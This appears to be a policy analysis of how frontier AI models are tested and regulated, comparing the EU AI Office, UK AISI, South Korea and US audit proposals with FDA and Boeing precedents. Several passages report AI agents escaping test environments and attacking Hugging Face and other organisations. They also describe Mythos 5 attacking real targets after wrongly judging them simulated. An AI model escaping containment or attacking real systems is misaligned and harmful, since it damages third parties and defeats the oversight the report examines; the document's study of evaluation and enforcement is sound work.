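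Article 94 gives developers the procedural rights that EU law already gave makers of other products. RGPD's *Article 94* explains that authorities must inform companies of proceedings that affect them, hear their arguments and let them challenge decisions. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The developer can see the documents that the findings mention, with confidential parts removed, and its outside lawyers and technical experts can usually see the Commission's full file. The Court of Justice of the European Union can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

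### The first four months

The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026 (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026), and it sent its first binding requests for information later that month. More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received them by 26 August, according to Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026).

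Only some of these requests were about safety. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) summarises an interview Virkkunen gave to Euractiv, a news outlet that covers EU affairs. The Commission had asked selected developers of the most advanced models how they prevent people or other AI systems from stealing a model, what access they give outside evaluators, what they do with those evaluators' recommendations and how they monitor use after release. It did not name the developers, and it left out some it had recently been in close contact with. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that a separate set of requests went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data or joined informal talks with the AI Office, so that figure is a poor guide to how many companies had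 to answer questions on safety.

By then the Commission had specific incidents to ask about. In July, agents running on OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests. Both companies informed the Commission before the public, officials said in Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). The briefings took place before the enforcement powers began, so they are not evidence that companies share more when they are compelled to.

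Virkkunen convened the scientific panel on 9 October, and the AI Office asked both companies about the incidents, as Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reported. On 6 November it asked how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. Virkkunen said in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) that the companies had filed the incident reports the Act requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture. It had learned of some incidents from the press, and the companies did not always know what their agents were doing. A company cannot report what it does not know, even when the law requires it to report incidents. This is an argument for a regulator that can also investigate for itself.

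The replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people who said the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only requested information from the companies. It had therefore not yet tested either company's models under Article 92, ordered a change or imposed a fine.

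The AI Office's powers may also be narrower than they look. The models in the summer's incidents were under test, and some lawyers argue that the Act applies only to models already on the market. Punto Informatico reported that a Commission official said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act would apply once a model escaped and affected the EU market. KultureGeek points out that Article 55 obliges providers of the most capable models to assess risks that arise from development. The companies may well take the question to court. If the courts accept the narrower reading, the AI Office could not compel access to an unreleased model, whereas UK AISI regularly tests such models by agreement.

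Formal proceedings would also be slow. Christoph considers the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, the closest precedent. The Commission opened a case against the social network X under that law in December 2023 and fined the company two years later. A developer might replace a frontier model several times in two years. Interim measures and binding commitments could work faster, but the Commission has not yet used them on an AI model.

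### Whether enforcement builds expertise

A body that enforces the law should in principle be able to read every major developer's safety documentation and compare their methods, while an institute sees what each company chooses to show it. Legislators who have passed a law also have a reason to fund the staff who apply it.

The AI Office's staffing gives this argument little support so far. In autumn 2025, the office planned to grow to about 160 staff by the end of the year, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. Its AI safety unit had no head at the time, and the post of lead scientific adviser was vacant although applications had closed the previous December. In mid-2026, the office had about 140 staff, apparently still short of its target. More than 40 of them worked in the safety unit, most with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity.

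The AI Office advertised salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, far below what AI companies pay. Recruitment took months, and some applicants accepted other jobs while they waited. The Office could hire only EU citizens and faced political pressure to balance nationalities. UK AISI could pay above normal civil service rates and hire people of almost any nationality for many technical posts. Its starting budget was more than double the AI Office's €46.5 million. Friederike Grosse-Holz left UK AISI for the AI Office, but at least two people moved the other way that year.

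These problems come mostly from the EU's employment rules and budget, so they do not show that enforcement drives technical people away. A British regulator with UK AISI's money and freedom to hire might have recruited just as well. But the AI Office's experience weakens the claim that legal power alone attracts expertise. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, wanted at least 200 people in the safety and compliance units alone.

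In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act and also gave the AI Office more to do. The Office's powers to request information and test models stayed the same, but it now also supervises AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, such as a chatbot from the model's developer, and AI systems in the largest online platforms and search engines. The Office could hire independent experts to help with the testing, but if it relied on them heavily, it would lose some of the in-house knowledge that supporters count among the main advantages of a combined body.

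### The Food and Drug Administration

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has both judged evidence and enforced the law for decades. A company that wants to sell a new drug runs the clinical trials and submits the data. The FDA's own doctors, statisticians and pharmacologists review the results, often reanalysing the data, and decide whether the drug may go on sale. The agency also inspects factories and trial sites, and it can withdraw an approval. To seize a product, get an injunction or prosecute a company, it has to go through the Department of Justice and the federal courts. The European Commission combines more functions, because it can impose fines itself.

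The FDA's most famous success depended on one body having both expertise and authority. In 1960, an American company applied to sell thalidomide as a sedative, which the law then allowed after 60 days unless the FDA objected. Frances Kelsey, the medical officer who reviewed the application, found the safety data inadequate and kept asking for more, which restarted the clock each time. The company gave up in 1962, after doctors abroad had linked the drug to severe birth defects that Kelsey had not known about when she first refused. She could act on her doubts because the company had to satisfy her that the drug was safe. An official at the AI Office with similar doubts about a model could ask questions and perhaps test it, but the model could usually stay on sale in the meantime.

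The painkiller Vioxx exposed a weakness of the combined design. The FDA approved it in 1999. A large trial in 2000 found more heart attacks among patients taking it than among those taking an older painkiller, but the label carried no clear warning until 2002, partly because the FDA had to negotiate the wording with the manufacturer, Merck. Merck withdrew the drug in 2004. That November David Graham, a safety officer at the FDA, told a Senate committee that the division that had approved a drug tended to resist later evidence against it. In 2007 Congress gave the agency power to order safety warnings and further studies, but kept approval and safety monitoring together there.

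The AI Office doesn't approve models, so it has less to defend when one turns out to be dangerous. But it could still develop a stake in its own decisions. If it accepted a developer's commitments and closed a case, a later evaluation showing that those commitments were inadequate would also be a criticism of the Office.

The FDA's expertise has been expensive. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees towards the review of their products, and the agency has used the money to hire more reviewers. The Ada Lovelace Institute suggested similar fees for AI and estimated that established safety regulators typically cost more than £100 million a year, well above the AI Office's €46.5 million. Drugs are also easier to judge than AI models. A pill stays the same after approval, and reviewers know roughly who will take it and for what illness. A developer can update a general-purpose model every few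 weeks, and customers can use it for almost anything. The FDA's record supports giving scientists a say in enforcement, but it doesn't show that they could judge AI models as reliably as drugs.

### Tests that fit the legal case

An evaluator that may have to prove an infringement has a reason to look for evidence that helps its case. Suppose the AI Office suspects that a developer has neglected the risk of cyberattacks. Its testers could try hundreds of combinations of prompts, tools and computing power, then report only the one in which the model did the most damage. Readers would overestimate the danger even if every number in the report were accurate. Although UK AISI could do the same to attract attention, it wouldn't be trying to prove an infringement.

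Defenders of the EU's design can reply that the developer has a chance to respond. It sees the preliminary findings, and its outside experts can examine the file and show that the model behaves differently under normal conditions. The Commission also knows that judges may read its findings, which should discourage it from relying on a misleading test. A developer that disputes a finding by UK AISI can complain in public, but it has no comparable procedure to make the institute respond.

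These safeguards work better against bad evidence that the Commission uses than against tests that it ran and then left out. The right to see the file does not cover the Commission's internal documents, so the Office might be able to withhold an abandoned test. If the Commission has also made the developer switch off its logs, the company may not know the test took place. The logging rule has a good purpose, since a developer that could see the questions might train its model to pass, but it makes selective reporting harder to detect.

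Court review has limits too. EU judges have traditionally left the Commission some discretion over complex technical assessments, and they may hear a case years after the evaluation. *A Robust Governance for the AI Act* (Novelli, Hacker and colleagues, 2024) calls the right to challenge the Commission's classification of a model a "double-edged sword", because it corrects mistakes but also lets wealthy companies delay stricter rules. The same is true of challenges to fines. If a developer offers commitments to avoid a long dispute, a court may never examine the tests that persuaded it.

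Novelli and colleagues would keep some AI tasks inside the Commission and give others to agencies at arm's length from it. Such an agency could test models without having to decide on penalties. A smaller reform would be to require the AI Office's testers to write down, before they start, which tests they will run and how they will judge the results. Drug companies have to do this for the trials they submit to the FDA. The Commission's rules on evaluations require it to state the purpose of a request for access but do not require a test plan.

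## Designs in between: legal access without sanctions, and private evaluators under public supervision

A legislature that wants to separate testing from penalties, but still compel developers by law, must decide who can demand access to a model, who judges whether it is safe enough, and who can punish a developer that refuses access or ignores the judgment. The EU gives all three powers to the European Commission, which may hire independent experts to run the tests. No British body has any of these powers specifically over frontier models.

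Several British proposals would let UK AISI demand access to models and leave judgments and penalties to a regulator. South Korea has written its institute into law but left the legal powers with a ministry. In the United States, the main plans of 2026 rely on private evaluators under public supervision.

### A statutory footing for UK AISI

British politicians often call for a "statutory footing" for UK AISI, but they mean different things by it. An Act of Parliament could establish the institute without requiring developers to give it access to their models. That would still make it harder for a minister to close the institute or change its remit. The Labour government first promised a footing of this kind. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*, the government wanted a statutory footing to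 strengthen the institute's voluntary work with developers.

Ministers later became less definite. In July 2025 an MP asked whether the government planned to give the institute statutory powers. The minister replied that existing regulators were best placed to regulate most AI systems at the point of use (Clark, 2025, *AI Security Institute*). This leaves open what should happen to the few models that UK AISI tests before anyone uses them.

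The Tony Blair Institute set out a fuller plan in 2024. UK AISI would become an independent body that monitored whether developers complied with safety rules and published its findings. Existing regulators would enforce the rules, perhaps joined later by a new one. In the meantime, ministers could impose penalties based on UK AISI's evidence. The precedent was the National Data Guardian, an adviser on health data who is independent of the health department. The Guardian issues guidance, while the Information Commissioner's Office holds the regulatory powers.

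The parallel is loose, because the Guardian mostly advises, whereas UK AISI would gather evidence about particular companies. The Tony Blair Institute opposed making UK AISI a regulator on the grounds that it would lose its position as a trusted technical body. But a developer may not trust UK AISI much more than it would trust a regulator if the evidence goes straight to a minister who can impose a fine.

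Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights went further on 14 September 2026. It proposed requiring developers of powerful models to submit new ones to UK AISI for testing, according to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*. A separate oversight body would be able to ban a system, order its withdrawal from the market and punish companies that broke the rules. The committee's chair, Alex Sobel, wanted a single regulator "with the teeth to ensure enforcement", he said in the committee's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*.

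The new body would also test systems itself and approve high-risk uses in advance, so Britain would have two public testers, probably competing for the same small pool of engineers. But the regulator would have staff who could understand UK AISI's reports and notice their weak points.

The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee proposed a neater division, described in the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. UK AISI would supply technical evidence, ministers would decide what risks society should accept, and a new regulator would enforce the resulting limits, with powers to pause risky training, delay a release or suspend a service. Suppose ministers had decided that no model on general sale should complete a certain simulated cyberattack more than once in ten attempts. If UK AISI measured a model doing so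 three times in ten, the regulator could hold it back. However, ministers would have to set such limits in advance, for tests that UK AISI may replace within months.

The Ada Lovelace Institute has also come to favour a separate regulator. In 2024 it wanted UK AISI and sector regulators to be able to block releases. By July 2026 it was calling for a dedicated regulator that could compel access to models and set conditions for their release, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) argues instead that UK AISI's technical expertise makes it well placed to become the regulator. Giving UK AISI the job would also be quicker, since the Tony Blair Institute expected a new regulatory function to take several years to set up.

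A right of access is worth little if a developer can ignore it without consequences, but a court can impose those consequences instead of the institute. When a company ignores a subpoena from the US National Transportation Safety Board, the Board can ask a federal court to enforce it. Parliament could let UK AISI go to the High Court in the same way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have offices in London, so a court order would have some force. But the Tony Blair Institute warned that if Britain demanded too much access, other countries might make similar demands that would put companies' trade secrets at risk.

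None of these proposals has become law. The government's deadline to answer the Joint Committee on Human Rights passed with no commitments, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reported that Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, defended voluntary testing in August 2026 but declined to rule out legislation. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute said in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that Narayan's October announcement contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers".

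In the House of Lords, Lord Tarassenko has proposed three amendments to the cybersecurity bill that concern statutory powers for UK AISI, according to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*. The government was resisting a separate amendment that would create a single cyber regulator. Mark Harper, a former Conservative minister, praised the institute in a June debate but wanted existing regulators to apply a set of common principles, rather than a single AI regulator, according to Parallel Parliament (2026). Britain already has at least 13 regulators with some responsibility for AI, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*.

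### South Korea's institute and ministry

South Korea opened its AI Safety Institute in November 2024 inside a government-funded research institute for electronics and telecommunications. The country's AI Basic Act, which came into force on 22 January 2026, gave the new institute a legal basis by allowing the Minister of Science and ICT to run a safety institute that analyses risks, develops evaluation methods and works with institutes abroad.

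The Act gives the legal powers to the ministry. Developers of systems trained with more than a set amount of computing power must assess and reduce risks throughout each system's life and report the results to the ministry. Its officials can demand documents, inspect a company's premises and order the company to stop or correct a violation. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, and the ministry promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines.

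The law secures the institute's existence but gives it no right of its own to demand a model. The institute isn't very separate from the enforcer either, because the minister who enforces the Act also decides how the institute operates. A developer therefore has little reason to assume that what it tells the scientists will stay with them, though it may not care when the fines are so small. For that reason, the Korean arrangement will provide little evidence of how companies would treat an institute tied to a regulator that could fine them billions, as the European Commission can.

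### Which tests to give to private firms

*Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared nine inspection regimes in other industries for guidance on dividing the work. Eight were American and covered aircraft certification, medical software, radio devices, company accounts, financial securities, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, government contractors and power grids. The ninth was the European regime for large online platforms.

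In each case they asked who developed the test, who collected the evidence and who judged it. They then compared the answers with conditions in the industry. They grouped four of these conditions as "criticality": how uncertain the risks were, how badly they could hurt third parties, how much it cost to verify a company's claims, and how sensitive the necessary information was. They also considered how few companies dominated the market, how rare the testers' skills were and how much the public cared. They scored all the conditions with rough proxies, such as measuring uncertainty by the length of international standards, rarity of skill by salaries, and public concern by Google News results.

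Public bodies did more of the auditing where the potential harm was high and a few companies dominated the market, most clearly in nuclear cybersecurity. For radio devices, where the potential harm is smaller and there are too many products for one agency to inspect, private auditors collected and judged the evidence, and the public body checked the auditors.

For AI, Stein and colleagues would give public bodies a direct part in tests that bear on national security or need access to a model's inner workings. A test report showing how to get instructions for a pathogen out of a model is itself dangerous, so as few people as possible should hold it. Private firms could run benchmarks (standard sets of tasks given to a model through its ordinary interface). They could also audit how a company manages risk and, in most cases, how it protects its models from theft. The public body would accredit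 these firms and set standards for their work, and it could appoint outside specialists for the sensitive tests.

Even with private evaluators, the public body would need a sizable staff. About 1,800 public employees worked on US aviation audits, and Stein and colleagues scaled that number to the size of the American AI industry in 2024 to get an estimate of 600 to 900. They called this estimate rough, but the US center's budget of about $10 million could not pay for nearly that many people.

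A larger weakness of the comparison, which Stein and colleagues acknowledge, is that they recorded who inspects in each industry but did not measure whether the inspections work. A legislature may have given a task to a public agency after a scandal, or because the agency already had the staff, and the arrangement may be poor. Nine cases are also too few to separate the effect of criticality from that of market concentration. The study is more useful for sorting AI tests by the harm that a leak or a careless tester could do.

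### American plans for review and audit

On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body for frontier AI. Companies would submit models up to 30 days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Participation would be voluntary at first and later become a condition of releasing a model in the United States. Three days after Hassabis published the plan, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar proposal, according to *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, an analysis of the plan by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank.

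The model for private evaluators under public supervision is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry-funded private body that oversees American stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. FINRA writes rules, inspects brokers, fines them and can expel them from the business. A close copy for AI would therefore both evaluate developers and punish them, as the EU does, but it would be a private body. A looser copy might only test models and leave the government to decide whether to keep one off the market.

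Nguyen and colleagues accept that such a body could be reasonable, but they object to leaving its funding and access undecided. As a warning, they cite the credit-rating agencies, which were paid by the issuers of the securities they rated and gave high ratings to many mortgage securities that failed in the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA tries to limit the industry's influence by giving public representatives a majority on its board. Nguyen and colleagues doubt that this is enough, because those representatives can develop their own conflicts of interest.

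They would instead divide the work according to who pays for it. Only funders outside the industry would pay for the standards that define what "safe" and "tested" mean, while AI companies would pay for shared testing tools. Institutions with a record of public service would run the evaluations, for example the RAND Corporation, which has long experience of classified research, paired with a civil-liberties group such as the Center for Democracy & Technology. Companies would commit both money and access for several years in the same agreement, so that they could not quietly withdraw either one. The evaluators would publish ratings, give detailed findings to the company in confidence and keep the most dangerous details classified.

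A commitment of several years would give a company less influence over its evaluators, though they would still want the company to renew the agreement. The plan's demand for access to models that a company uses only internally is easier to defend. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped during a test, and a review in the 30 days before a release can easily come too late to prevent such an accident.

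Some of the companies that evaluators would examine support independent testing. According to TechRadar's *Nowhere in the world, including the UK*, OpenAI has called for mandatory national rules with independent assessments. The article also points out that rich companies can afford to comply with such rules more easily than small ones. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* reports that in November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, included auditing and independent evaluators among his principles for legislation. Leicht, in *send them in*, wants the US government to secure outside evaluators' access to the laboratories. He fears that the main alternative, a large role for national security agencies, would put AI beyond democratic oversight.

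State legislators have also taken up private auditing. Illinois has an audit law, SB 315, and California lawmakers have worked on two bills. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the state's attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models. Developers could have used a certificate as a defence in lawsuits over injury or property damage. This approach rewards developers for submitting to tests instead of punishing them for refusing, but it would give them a reason to look for the most lenient certifier. AB 1405 would require auditors to enrol with a state agency, which would also take reports of misconduct.

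The Congress elected in November 2026 first meets in January 2027. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) reports that before the elections, Senator Bernie Sanders and Congressman Greg Casar had proposed a ban on developing superintelligence and a wider moratorium until the country has safety regulations. The podcast host Wiblin counts at least 250 Democrats in the new House and 56 in the new Senate. An AI bill might find the 60 Senate votes it needs to pass, but overriding a veto by President Trump would take 67 votes there and 290 in the House. Wiblin thinks Congress has a better chance of adding money for the US center to a budget or defence bill, which is hard for a president to veto. That money would pay for more public testing but wouldn't settle who may demand access to a model.

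### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Stein and colleagues found public bodies heavily involved at every step in aviation, among other industries. Yet Boeing employees did much of the checking of the 737 MAX, under an authorisation the company had held since 2009 that let them approve parts of a design on the FAA's behalf. They legally represented the FAA, but Boeing chose, paid and managed them. Under the older system, the FAA appointed individual engineers, who were also on the company's payroll but reported directly to the agency.

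MCAS, a piece of flight-control software on Boeing's 737 MAX, could push the plane's nose down based on a single sensor. Boeing made MCAS much more powerful during development, and key FAA staff did not learn of the change. Faulty sensor readings triggered it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

The official inquiries differed on how far delegation was to blame. An international panel of aviation authorities concluded in October 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess it independently, and found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing engineers who acted for the agency. In September 2020 the House transportation committee reported that some of these engineers had known of safety concerns and had not passed them on. In an internal Boeing survey from 2016, 39% of respondents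 said they had perceived undue pressure. But an expert committee appointed by the transportation secretary found in January 2020 that delegation was sound in principle and recommended improving it. That December, Congress kept delegation but required the FAA to approve the individual engineers and forbade companies to interfere with their work.

A private evaluator of AI models would be more independent than Boeing's engineers, who were checking the work of the company their careers depended on. The Boeing case is therefore strongest as evidence against relying on developers' tests of their own models. It also suggests that a supervisor needs its own technical staff, because the FAA could have kept the assessment of MCAS but did not know enough to see why it should.

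An outside evaluator still has a reason to be lenient if the developer can hire somebody else next time. Stein and colleagues distinguish auditors chosen by the company from those appointed by a public body. They cite an experiment by Esther Duflo and colleagues in Gujarat, India, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. The auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck some of the readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit, and the factories then polluted less.

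A government could do much the same for AI by choosing the evaluator for each model, charging every developer a standard fee and having its own institute repeat some of the tests. Repeating the tests would be the difficult part, because two competent teams may get different results from the same model if they use different prompts, tools or amounts of computing power. Chimney smoke is easier to check, since anyone with the right instrument can do it. The institute would need enough skilled staff to tell a lenient test from an honest difference in method.

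## Whether testing by consent gives lasting access to models

Supporters of keeping institutes separate from regulators think that developers show more to testers they trust than to officials who can compel them. In September 2026 UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that the institute's "trusted relationships" let it test models that represent industry-wide jumps in capability, according to the Indian newspaper Mint. Critics reply that companies can withdraw access they give voluntarily. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, wrote that an institute relying on voluntary cooperation "has no teeth", as reported in TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

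Anthropic had just released Claude Mythos 5.1, one of its most capable models, without first showing it to UK AISI, and both men were responding to that.

### UK AISI's record

Some developers withheld access from the beginning. Rowe's *MPs on AI* reports that in 2024 the House of Commons science committee found the institute had been unable to test some companies' models before release, despite the agreement at Bletchley. The committee wanted the next government to name those companies.

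Access later improved. In October 2025 Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told Parliament that the AI Security Institute had tested over 30 models, some before release and some after. The table lists important models the institute had access to, and the one that Anthropic withheld. It draws on press reports, statements in Parliament and the institute's publications.

| Model | Developer | Year | UK AISI's access |
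|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | Anthropic | 2024 | Before release, jointly with the US institute |
| o1 | OpenAI | 2024 | Before release, jointly with the US institute |
| Gemini 3 | Google DeepMind | 2025 | Before release |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | 2025 | Before release, for tests of whether it acts against users' intentions |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 2026 | Tests of its ability to carry out cyberattacks |
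| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 2026 | Before release |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2026 | Some safety filters off; the model's raw reasoning |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 2026 | Before release |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 2026 | None before release |

UK AISI's access to Mythos 5 went well beyond what a paying customer gets. Its *Incident Report* explains that the institute tests models with some safety filters disabled and with access to the open internet. If a filter blocks a question about hacking, testers learn how good the filter is but not what the model could do without it. The institute's researchers also read the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts or answers, according to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*.

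They needed that reasoning to study the July 2026 incident, in which agents under test acted against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs of a single hacking challenge. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed the setting in simulations and found that Mythos 5 often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. A tester who saw only the attacks would have known much less about what had gone wrong.

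Anthropic kept cooperating after this embarrassing incident and published its own analysis on 23 October, the same day as the institute. Kumari describes the work as a joint review in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. This supports the view that trust can lead to deep access. But the European Commission can legally demand a model's weights and source code, which in principle gives it deeper access than UK AISI described in this case.

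The institute's publications show that companies often agree to testing, but outsiders cannot work out how often they refuse. After Google DeepMind provided Gemini 3 for testing, an MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same with their latest models. Narayan replied in a written answer in January 2026 that the government does not give a running commentary on which models it is testing.

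Losing early access does less damage when a model later goes on general sale, because the institute can then buy access like anyone else. It can also test models that anyone can download. In 2026 the institute found that two of these, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If it could study only downloadable models, its warnings about hacking might come roughly that late. Mythos 5.1 never went on general sale, so a developer's refusal to give access before release could leave the institute with no access at all.

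### The EU and Mythos

In April 2026, UK AISI was testing Claude Mythos Preview, but the AI Office had no hands-on access to the model. The Decoder reported that by May the European Commission had held "four to five meetings" with Anthropic about it. A Commission spokesperson would not speculate on whether access would follow, and avoided the question of whether the Commission had requested it.

Farrell (2026), in *How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos*, praised the speed of the British response but thought it lacked enforcement power, which the EU could add. But the EU could not use that power until August, so that spring both Britain and the EU depended on Anthropic's consent, and only Britain got it. UK AISI's larger technical team and its earlier work with the company may explain the difference. Anthropic may also have been wary of a body that would soon be able to fine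 it, though the same prospect did not stop OpenAI from offering the Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber in May without waiting for a demand.

Pressure on Anthropic grew meanwhile. Thirty members of the European Parliament, from six political groups, called for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, to get access to Mythos. A parliamentary committee invited Anthropic to a public hearing, but the company declined because of the short notice. In June it agreed in principle to give ENISA access. The agency was testing Mythos 5 by 10 September, according to TNW's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. Anthropic kept its promise, but ENISA started testing more than three months after the agreement and five months after the company announced Mythos Preview. OpenAI gave the agency access to GPT-6 Astra within about a week of the model's release.

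It is unclear whether the AI Act helped ENISA get Mythos 5. The agency got the model about five weeks after the Commission's powers under the Act began, but Anthropic had agreed in principle before then, and the Commission has not said whether pressure made a difference. ENISA also doesn't enforce the Act. When OpenAI made its offer in May, the Commission named ENISA, the AI Office and its own digital department as possible recipients. Developers may find it easier to open a model to a cybersecurity agency than to the office that investigates them, although ENISA was also an obvious choice for testing a model known for its hacking ability. Neither Anthropic nor the Commission has said which configuration of Mythos 5 ENISA received, so its access may be more limited than UK AISI's.

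### Mythos 5.1 and the White House

By September 2026 the American government was already restricting who could use American models. On 12 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic an export control directive to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI. American senators complained in their *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) that the Commerce Department had relied on an "infrequently used authority" without disclosing its national security concern at the time.

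Later that month the White House asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. Officials described such arrangements as voluntary, but TNW's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* reported that companies would need government approval for their lists of partners.

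The government lifted its June restrictions at the end of the month. Anthropic released Fable 5 more widely, but could restore access to Mythos 5 only for a limited group of approved American organisations. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that UK AISI was able to test Mythos 5 in July despite this restriction.

On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners. Eight days later, Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported that the company had declined to submit the model to UK AISI. British officials feared that Washington would become the only place where governments reviewed frontier models. According to the Financial Times, comparable American organisations got access. That week Anthropic also promised "wide-ranging access" to an institute that had reviewed the cybersecurity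 incidents at OpenAI, so it was still willing to open its models to outside evaluators of its own choosing.

The Financial Times called this the first time a company had kept a major model from the institute before launch. That is hard to reconcile with the refusals MPs found in 2024, unless none of them involved a major model. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* makes the safer, narrower claim that Anthropic had not left the institute out before. The Cabinet Office replied that UK AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release the previous week. De Zoete made the same point in his letter acknowledging that the institute did not have Anthropic's latest model.

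On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from British testers until American agencies had reviewed them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior official told Politico that the White House wanted to secure American systems before companies shared new models with partners, and that this had been its policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, whose report appeared in Business Standard. The companies and the White House did not immediately respond to Reuters, according to CNA.

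On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed the request and that American developers could again give Britain early access. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) carried the news the next day. Narayan had lobbied for the change, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*.

*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) says that access returned after 17 days, which is the time between the two newspaper reports. The gap was at least 40 days when measured from the launch of Mythos 5.1. Permission to share also doesn't prove that Anthropic shared Mythos 5.1. UK AISI had published no evaluation of the model by late November, although it may have tested it privately.

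LBC says that Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 because the White House asked it to. This is plausible, but the dates leave some doubt. Politico reported the request more than three weeks after the launch, and the Russian newspaper Kommersant dates the decision to late September, too late to explain what Anthropic did on 1 September. The official's remark about a standing policy suggests that the policy began earlier. But OpenAI showed GPT-6 Astra to UK AISI before releasing it on 3 September, so American agencies must either have finished with Astra first or applied the policy unevenly. Anthropic's explanation was that Mythos 5.1 was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations", but this had also been true of Mythos 5. The company had also paused some external cyber evaluations after the July incident, which might be part of the reason.

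### Whether a British law would have helped

Critics such as Newton-Rex concluded that governments should make independent testing compulsory. Such a law would work well against a company that refuses testing in order to save time or avoid embarrassment. In the September case, however, the company's own government supported at least part of its refusal.

A British law requiring developers to submit their models might still have overcome a request from the White House. Anthropic could have replied that it was legally required to submit them, which it could not say about a voluntary agreement. But the White House would then have had a reason to turn its request into an order, as the Commerce Department had done in June. Anthropic would have had to break either British or American law. It would almost certainly have obeyed the American order, because its leaders, most of its staff and most of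 its business are in the United States.

Britain also could not have avoided an order like the one in June by sending its testers to the United States. UK AISI announced a San Francisco office in 2024, but the June directive covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including those who worked for Anthropic.

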